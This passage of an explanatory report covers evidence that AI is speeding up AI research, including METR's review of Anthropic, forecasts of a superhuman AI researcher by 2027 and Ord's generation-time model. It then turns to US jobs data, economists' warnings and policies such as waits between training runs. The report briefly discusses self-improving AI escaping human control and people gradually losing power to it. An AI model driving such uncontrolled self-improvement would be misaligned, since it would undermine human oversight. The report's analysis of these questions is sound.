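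METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes models Anthropic has not released. The best scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement was that the rate of improvement had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

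When METR included other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise and account for part of the doubling. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's models look worse than they are.

A one-time jump could also look like an acceleration. Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than its predecessors, and a company can make that step only once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledged that the public models alone could support this reading, but argued that the unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos and a line 1.63 times as steep afterwards as before, and thought this matched the data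 quite well. Progress has sped up on either reading, but the size of the change depends on how one draws the line through a small number of models.

Even if AI progress has sped up, AI itself might not be the cause. Epoch AI had earlier found faster progress on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Companies could have invented the new training method behind these models without help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the speed-up it saw at Anthropic, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. It thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

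Most of the evidence for both judgements is secret. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Readers can therefore check the scores more easily than the explanation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or Anthropic's systems.

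*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2" in its August risk report, but in the private version called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a doubling because of AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

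### What a doubling implies about researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. Cotra also works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power, and AI has so far sped up mainly the algorithms. If each contributes half of normal progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, though Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Progress in algorithms depends on researchers and experiments. If these are equally important and the number of experiments cannot grow faster, researchers' output has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra's final estimate is that researchers'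 output has to rise about tenfold.

That is equivalent to giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. It is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff were informally reporting by the autumn. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both numbers are very rough and the squaring step depends on an assumption about chips and researchers that Whitfill and Wu could not confirm.

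The newer surveys also do not show whether acceleration can sustain itself. If reported productivity rose from fourfold to twelvefold in about six months while scores rose by about 15 points, productivity grew by roughly 8% per point, no more than Cunningham and colleagues had found. The labour speed-up would then be large mainly because capability rose so quickly.

### Acceleration in a narrow set of skills

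METR's index consists mostly of tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, so it is a good measure of what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capability, the skills that help improve AI algorithms. The core loop requires improvement only in narrow capability, and not in broad capability, which covers the skills that produce most of what the economy sells.

The two could diverge because narrow skills are easier to practise. An AI system trying to make a training program run faster can test a change in minutes by timing the program. A hospital manager may need a year to find out whether a new staff rota works, and even then has only one result to learn from. Better algorithms help a model learn from data, but they may do little to help it learn the manager's job if nobody has collected the relevant data.

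Broad capability also accelerates only if its response to algorithmic efficiency does not shrink too fast. Suppose the total feedback on efficiency is 1.2, above the threshold of 1. If each further 1% of efficiency also makes broad capability 0.3% less responsive to the next improvement, the total for broad capability is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below the threshold. Algorithms then improve faster and faster while progress in broad capability slows.

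Most jobs could survive a narrow acceleration in AI progress. Programmers and some mathematicians would face much better machines every few months, but teachers, managers and salespeople would see only gradual improvement in their software, and plumbers might see none. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

Occupations that are protected from automation by a lack of data could lose that protection suddenly. A narrow system optimizing its test scores might discover how to learn a new job from a few examples, as people do, and all of these occupations would then be open to automation.

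An acceleration could also run out if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, but making it a hundred times cheaper cuts the total only to $50.5 million. Progress is fast at first, but the whole process cannot become more than twice as efficient unless someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and METR's single year of faster progress is too short to rule one out.

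### The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its automated ones, even if it got the best human team in the world in exchange. All of them now expect this to happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most confident of them, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

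They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This second forecast requires broad capability, so the first could come true without it if the acceleration is narrow.

They start from the estimate that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, roughly the result of attributing 80% of METR's estimated speed-up to AI. They put this five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's research speed of 1.5 to 2 times normal for late 2026 is not directly comparable, because it covers only algorithms. If algorithms provide half of normal progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 means that algorithms are improving about 2.4 times as fast.

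Lifland and colleagues then project several trends forward:

| What they extend or model | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's reported productivity, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extra research productivity per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
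| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the evidence behind them is not independent. Nearly all rest on data from one company, and several on METR's estimate or the staff's self-reports. If the true speed-up were a factor of 1.4 and AI were responsible for 80% of it, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so a result of that size would have given people little reason to change their dates.

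The full model also failed to anticipate the speed-up. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues kept the runs that happened to match the new figure and have not worked out why the rest were wrong. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they had begun to rely more on how much AI speeds up programming, and their dates had barely changed. They published the November update quickly and said it might contain errors. The evidence justifies taking 2027 much more seriously than before, but the forecast that it is the likely year depends heavily on a speed-up that may prove smaller or temporary.

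### How long each generation takes

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is a mathematical paper about what happens if the loop is strong enough. Most models have growth that either slows down, stays exponential or reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that there are other possibilities in between. For example, the rate of improvement might depend on capability A in this way:

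dA/dt = A log A

A then grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. Starting from 10, it passes 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, this is self-sustaining acceleration without an intelligence explosion.

The kind of growth depends on what Ord calls the generation time, which is how long AI systems take to build their successors. If every generation takes six months, capability improves only twice a year, so it cannot become infinite by any date, however large each improvement is. If the generation time instead keeps halving, from six months to three and then to six weeks, infinitely many generations would fit into one year. Capability could then grow without limit within that year, even if each generation improved by only the same small amount.

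Training runs, experiments and chip deliveries all take time, so the time between AI generations would stop shrinking at some point. Ord concludes that infinite runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Slower growth could still take machines far past human ability within a few AI generations, so his conclusion offers workers and governments little reassurance.

### Figures that only the companies have

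Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers asked different questions. METR measured how much faster progress had become, while Cunningham and colleagues asked whether it would keep accelerating without additional people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues also relied on the staff survey from the spring, before most of the recent gains. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra notes that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the gains compound. Whether they will compound depends on the elasticities, and the public evidence on those is poor.

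AI companies could supply most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them how much computing they have used to train each model since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI models. They also want to know what share of technical advances AI systems produce. With these figures, economists could replace the guesses behind the 15% threshold and see whether the gain per point is rising towards it.

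The best evidence would come from experiments inside the companies. Managers could randomly give some teams extra researchers and others extra chips, then compare the results to test directly whether chips are the bottleneck. Since people are expensive, a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead, or at least ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. It could measure the remaining elasticity by assigning models of different quality to similar teams.

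Researchers would need to test the same models regularly on messy work, as well as on coding and mathematics, to tell a narrow acceleration from a broad one. The results would be much better evidence about the danger to ordinary jobs than the speed of AI research is.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep much of this secret, as Anthropic's redactions show. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

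## Jobs data and the economists' warning, 2022–2026

AI companies keep their research records private, but governments and payroll firms publish employment figures every month. Economists have searched these figures for effects of AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They most often test a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

### Amodei's forecast

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025), Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He could imagine cancer being cured and the economy growing by 10% a year while a fifth of people had no job. The forecast runs until May 2030, so it has not failed yet, and the word "could" will make it hard to refute even then.

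Losing half of all entry-level office jobs fits the forecast's lower unemployment figure, 10%, better than its upper one, 20%. In October 2026 the American labour force had 170.7 million people, of whom 7.1 million were unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). For unemployment to reach 10%, another ten million people would have to be out of work. If they all came from entry-level office jobs, and half of those jobs had gone, there must have been 20 million to begin with, about one job in eight. For unemployment to reach 20%, another 27 million people would have to be out of work, which by the same reasoning requires 54 million entry-level office jobs, a third of all employment. The upper figure therefore also requires heavy losses among experienced or manual workers. The forecast's speed is less of a problem, since American unemployment rose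 from 5% to 10% in under two years during the Great Recession.

Amodei's account of what AI does to jobs has since changed several times, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass of people with very low wages or no work. In May he said that if machines did 90% of a job, people would do the other 10% all day and become ten times as productive. In June he argued that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". As Lichtenberg recounts them, none of these statements included a new figure or date.

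The May 2026 version describes a consultant who hands the analysis to a machine and spends all day with clients. This arrangement protects jobs only if customers buy ten times as much. Amodei cited the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. This does happen with some products, but demand for others, such as tax returns, is unlikely to rise tenfold.

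Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, was less worried in July 2026. He found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. No occupation in the O*NET database, which Frey and Osborne had also used, had all its tasks done by Claude. McCrory did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI".

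### Unemployment and the labour share

American unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, according to the official release reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics had put it at 4.6% a year earlier. The rate has therefore moved away from Amodei's forecast range since he gave it.

The fall is less encouraging than it looks because the labour force shrank by 178,000 in November and by a million over the year, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. But if that million had all kept looking and found nothing, the unemployment rate would still be only about 4.6%. The number of people outside the labour force who want a job also changed little in October.

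Employers also cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in this survey as statistically significant only if it is about 122,000 or more, so the loss is too small to show that employment fell. Job growth was still slow, averaging 47,000 a month over three months, but this can be explained without AI. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), points out that with almost no net immigration, this growth is fast enough to keep unemployment from rising. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests that employers may be cutting back on hiring because of high interest rates and inflation.

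The data on the office jobs that Amodei worried about are mixed. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting but also cleaning and temporary work, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026. Employment in the information industries, such as publishing and telecommunications, fell by 33,000 in the three months to October.

The labour share gives more reason for concern. Workers received 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the year, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay after inflation rose by 0.7%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) instead measures pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. On that measure, 2026 is on course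 to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Almost every model of full automation predicts a falling labour share, but this fall began too early for AI to have started it. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a November speech that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started to decline in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Similarly, Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the surprising productivity gains so far came before AI could have caused them (Roytburg, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026). Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, attributes part of the pattern to the hiring surge of 2022, when firms took on so many people that output per worker fell. It has been recovering since.

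The national figures are consistent with AI having made the recent decline steeper, but not with anything like explosive growth so far. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly growth is volatile. Since late 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, almost exactly the average since 1947.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most influential evidence that people have lost jobs to AI concerns workers in their early twenties. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published it in August 2025 as *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering several million workers from 2021 to July 2025. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared employment before and after late 2022.

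Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and pay hardly changed. The losses came mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than as an aid.

The timing makes this hard to interpret. Technology companies had over-hired during the pandemic, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates from almost zero to more than 5% between March 2022 and July 2023. A company that stops growing usually stops hiring before it lays anyone off, which hurts young workers most. A hiring freeze unrelated to AI could therefore also have spared older workers.

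Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to remove causes other than AI by comparing workers within the same firm in the same month. If a firm short of money cuts its staff in the least exposed jobs by 5% and its young programmers by 18%, the comparison subtracts the 5% shared across the firm and leaves 13 percentage points. Their results also changed little when they excluded technology firms. But if high interest rates lead a firm to cancel its software projects while keeping its warehouse running, its young programmers lose jobs for a reason unrelated to AI, and the comparison cannot separate that loss from the effect of AI.

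The decline has continued, which strengthens the case that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and ADP now run a Canaries Dashboard that tracks 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the dashboard showed employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations shrinking by more than 4% a year. The effects of over-hiring from 2021 should have faded by then. Interest rates are still high, so they remain a possible cause.

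A loss on this scale would barely show up in the national figures. If there are four million such workers, a 4% fall removes 160,000 jobs in a year. Even if nobody who lost one of those jobs found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point.

The Budget Lab at Yale University looked for wider disruption and found none. In October 2025 Martha Gimbel and her colleagues measured how fast the mix of occupations was changing, using the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the mix of an earlier month. If a town goes from 60 clerks and 40 carers to 55 and 45, the measure is 5%. In the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared, it rose only about one percentage point more than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread, and the shift had begun before ChatGPT. This is good evidence against a general upheaval but weak evidence about beginners,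 because a firm that stops hiring junior lawyers and keeps its senior ones hardly changes the mix of occupations.

McCrory's result also conflicts less with the Stanford one than it first appears to, because he measured unemployment while Brynjolfsson and his co-authors measured employment. Official surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one isn't counted in the unemployment rate for programmers or paralegals. In October 2026, 778,000 unemployed people were looking for their first job. McCrory himself acknowledged that hiring of young people had softened in exposed jobs.

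Estimates of which workers are "exposed" to AI also depend on how exposure is measured. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures. Two use records of what people do with Claude or with Microsoft's Copilot. The others use experts' judgements, ChatGPT's ratings of how useful it would be, or the AI skills that employers ask for in job advertisements. The measures not based on actual use give higher figures, and the five differ most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, who seem most at risk. A finding about exposed workers deserves more trust if it holds under more than one measure.

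Taken together, the studies indicate that AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but they provide little evidence that it has raised overall unemployment.

### Students who expect fewer jobs

Students are already turning away from computing, while economists still disagree about AI's effect on jobs. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at American universities fell by more than 12% in the autumn of 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures that Business Standard reported in October. Over two years, it fell by 18% among undergraduates and 27% among graduate students. Total undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose slightly.

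An 18-year-old who avoids computer science in 2026 is forecasting the job market of 2030. The enrolment figure therefore reflects what students expect, along with what they have heard about friends who could not find work. Lower enrolment also affects that job market, because fewer students now means fewer new programmers in four years, which will tend to raise pay and reduce unemployment among those who did enrol. If AI can do the whole job by then, the smaller class size won't protect them, because the cost of using AI will cap every programmer's pay.

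### Why an explosion could escape the jobs figures

Payroll records don't measure how much AI contributes to AI research, which is what an intelligence explosion depends on. Young programmers' employment could fall 4% a year whether AI progress is about to slow or to accelerate sharply.

AI researchers are also a very small share of the labor force. The published unemployment rate moves in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, or about 170,000 people. If leading AI companies employed 10,000 researchers and replaced all of them with AI, the rate would rise by about six thousandths of a point. The survey therefore could not detect the replacement that matters most for an intelligence explosion, although Vinge expected technological unemployment to be a symptom of the approaching Singularity.

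McCrory conceded that if AI began to automate innovation itself, standard economic models would allow something like a singularity. His forecast for July 2027 therefore assumes that this will not happen before then. That assumption could be tested with the elasticities and research records that Cunningham and colleagues ask for, but not with jobs data.

### "We Must Act Now"

Economists made their most prominent collective warning on 13 July 2026. Brynjolfsson organised it with Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced it in *We Must Act Now* (2026) with more than 200 signatures, including 16 from Nobel laureates. Axios reported that the number of signatures grew to nearly 2,000 within days.

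In the four-sentence statement, the signers warn that AI may become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years. They say this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and could bring both large-scale job displacement and large gains in living standards. They conclude that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these effects and to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

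The statement does not mention self-improving AI or give any other reason why AI might become so powerful so quickly. Its organisers were already familiar with the idea of self-improving AI. Cunningham works at METR and co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Korinek has spent years on economic models in which machines automate research, and was on leave at Anthropic when the statement came out.

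The warning was probably easier to sign because it left out the mechanism. People can want to prepare for job losses without agreeing on whether an intelligence explosion would cause them. The economists Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, who agree about little else in politics, both signed. So did Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who has long doubted large claims about AI and productivity but has lately grown more worried about near-term disruption. He welcomed the call to "redirect AI" to benefit workers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also signed. Amadori and colleagues quote his estimate that superhuman intelligence is probably 5 to 20 years away.

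That breadth makes it difficult to imagine what would prove the 2026 signers mistaken, since they say only what may happen and propose no particular tax, payment or law. The 1964 memorandum on cybernation, by contrast, committed to a diagnosis and a remedy, and events showed the diagnosis to be wrong. Cunningham explained the 2026 signers' caution by comparing their position to "driving in the fog", and he asked for a joint effort to see more clearly.

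Many economists expected less upheaval. A month before the statement, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The sample is small, and the answers do not contradict the statement, which calls large-scale displacement a risk. An economist could sign it while thinking that risk fairly small.

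### Fears that could fulfil themselves

Robert Shiller, who won the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, had made a different objection a few weeks earlier. He thought that fears about AI and jobs were warranted but that people should temper them, because frenzied fear could become a self-fulfilling prophecy (Cirrone, 2026, *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy*).

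Workers who expect to lose their jobs may save more and put off buying cars and houses. Shops and builders would then sell less and need fewer staff, whether or not a machine could do the work. Employers can also reduce employment by leaving posts empty because they expect AI to fill them soon. Axios described chief executives doing this in 2025, and disclosed that its own managers had to explain why AI could not do a job before advertising it.

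The young workers in the Stanford study may have been hurt partly by firms' expectations of better AI. Payroll records look the same whether a firm has stopped hiring junior analysts because it expects better AI or has already replaced them. But unemployment of 4.0% is hard to reconcile with an economy-wide slump caused by fear.

This kind of slump would also be easier to cure than job losses from full automation, because higher total spending could still put people back to work, as it did in the 1960s. Shiller's warning is a good reason to avoid exaggerated forecasts, but people still need to hear about a real danger so they can prepare for it.

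### Paying people or slowing the machines

Amodei has made proposals of both kinds. In 2025 he suggested a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of an AI model to redistribute. He noted that this would be against his own financial interest. Axios reckoned that the tax might raise trillions of dollars if AI became as powerful as he expected. Raising $1 trillion a year would require AI companies to have about $33 trillion in revenue, roughly the size of the American economy today. On revenue of $100 billion, the tax would raise $3 billion, or a little over $400 for each person now unemployed. The tax would sensibly raise the most when machines did most of the paid work, but it would do little for the first people to lose their jobs.

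By June 2026 Amodei was also calling for a universal basic income and for wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Congress is likely to start with more familiar measures. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects the Democrats, who take control in January 2027, to propose job-creation incentives and more money for education and training.

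In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

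| Proposal | Effect on people who lose work | Effect on AI that improves itself |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Helps while people can still do some other job better or more cheaply than machines | None |
| Wage insurance | Softens a pay cut, but only for people who find another job | None |
| Token tax of 3% | Pays little at first and more as AI companies grow | Leaves slightly less money for chips |
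| Universal basic income | Provides support whether or not there are jobs | None |
| Wait of 60–90 days | Delays better models, but not layoffs due to models already on sale | Limits how often AI can help to build a much stronger successor |
| Power to block training | The same | Can stop the next model altogether |

The wait directly affects what Ord calls the generation time. If every new model were much stronger than the last, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. Progress could then no longer become infinite in a finite time, although four large improvements in a year might still be more than society could handle. The rule also gives companies a reason to take many small steps, none of which counts as "much stronger".

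In principle, the two kinds of policy complement each other. Slower development gives legislatures time to set up payments, and people with a secure income have less reason to fight over each new machine. But neither can replace the other, because a basic income would not keep a dangerous AI under control, and a 90-day wait would not help a paralegal whose firm already has a model good enough to do the work.

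In May 2025, Amodei said that AI development could be steered but not stopped. Eighteen months later, he wanted government to be able to stop particular training runs, though he still opposed a general pause.

### Motives on each side

Amodei most clearly connects the two concerns. He told Axios that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage because they create economic value. If machines take over that work, people lose bargaining power as well as pay. I. J. Good had made a similar point with his story of the men at the power switch. Amadori and colleagues find the idea among some people who fear human extinction. In this view, people might gradually hand over control as AI replaces them in economic, political and social roles, without a sudden machine revolt.

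Amadori and colleagues also describe a group that is concerned mainly with power and expects whichever country or company automates AI research first to gain a lead that nobody can close. This group treats job losses as a side issue. People who hold the replacement doctrine worry about unemployment and concentrated wealth but don't expect an intelligence explosion, so they can support a basic income and see no need for a 90-day wait.

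Critics suspect the AI companies of self-interest both when they warn about job losses and when they propose regulation. Amodei said that critics respond to his warnings about jobs by saying he is "just hyping it up", because a machine that can replace half of all junior office workers is attractive to customers and investors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's proposal to regulate the pace of development "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed "We Must Act Now", according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

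The suspicion is reasonable, but some interests favor exaggerating job losses from AI and others favor playing them down. A company that announces it will cause mass unemployment invites taxes and hostile voters, and a calm report from its chief economist might serve it better. Other employers have reason to blame AI for layoffs. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike cited AI when it cut 500 jobs, which sounds better to shareholders than weak sales or past overhiring. Politicians who fear alarming workers or losing ground to China have reason to play the danger down. Payroll records and the companies' research data are therefore better guides than anyone's motives.
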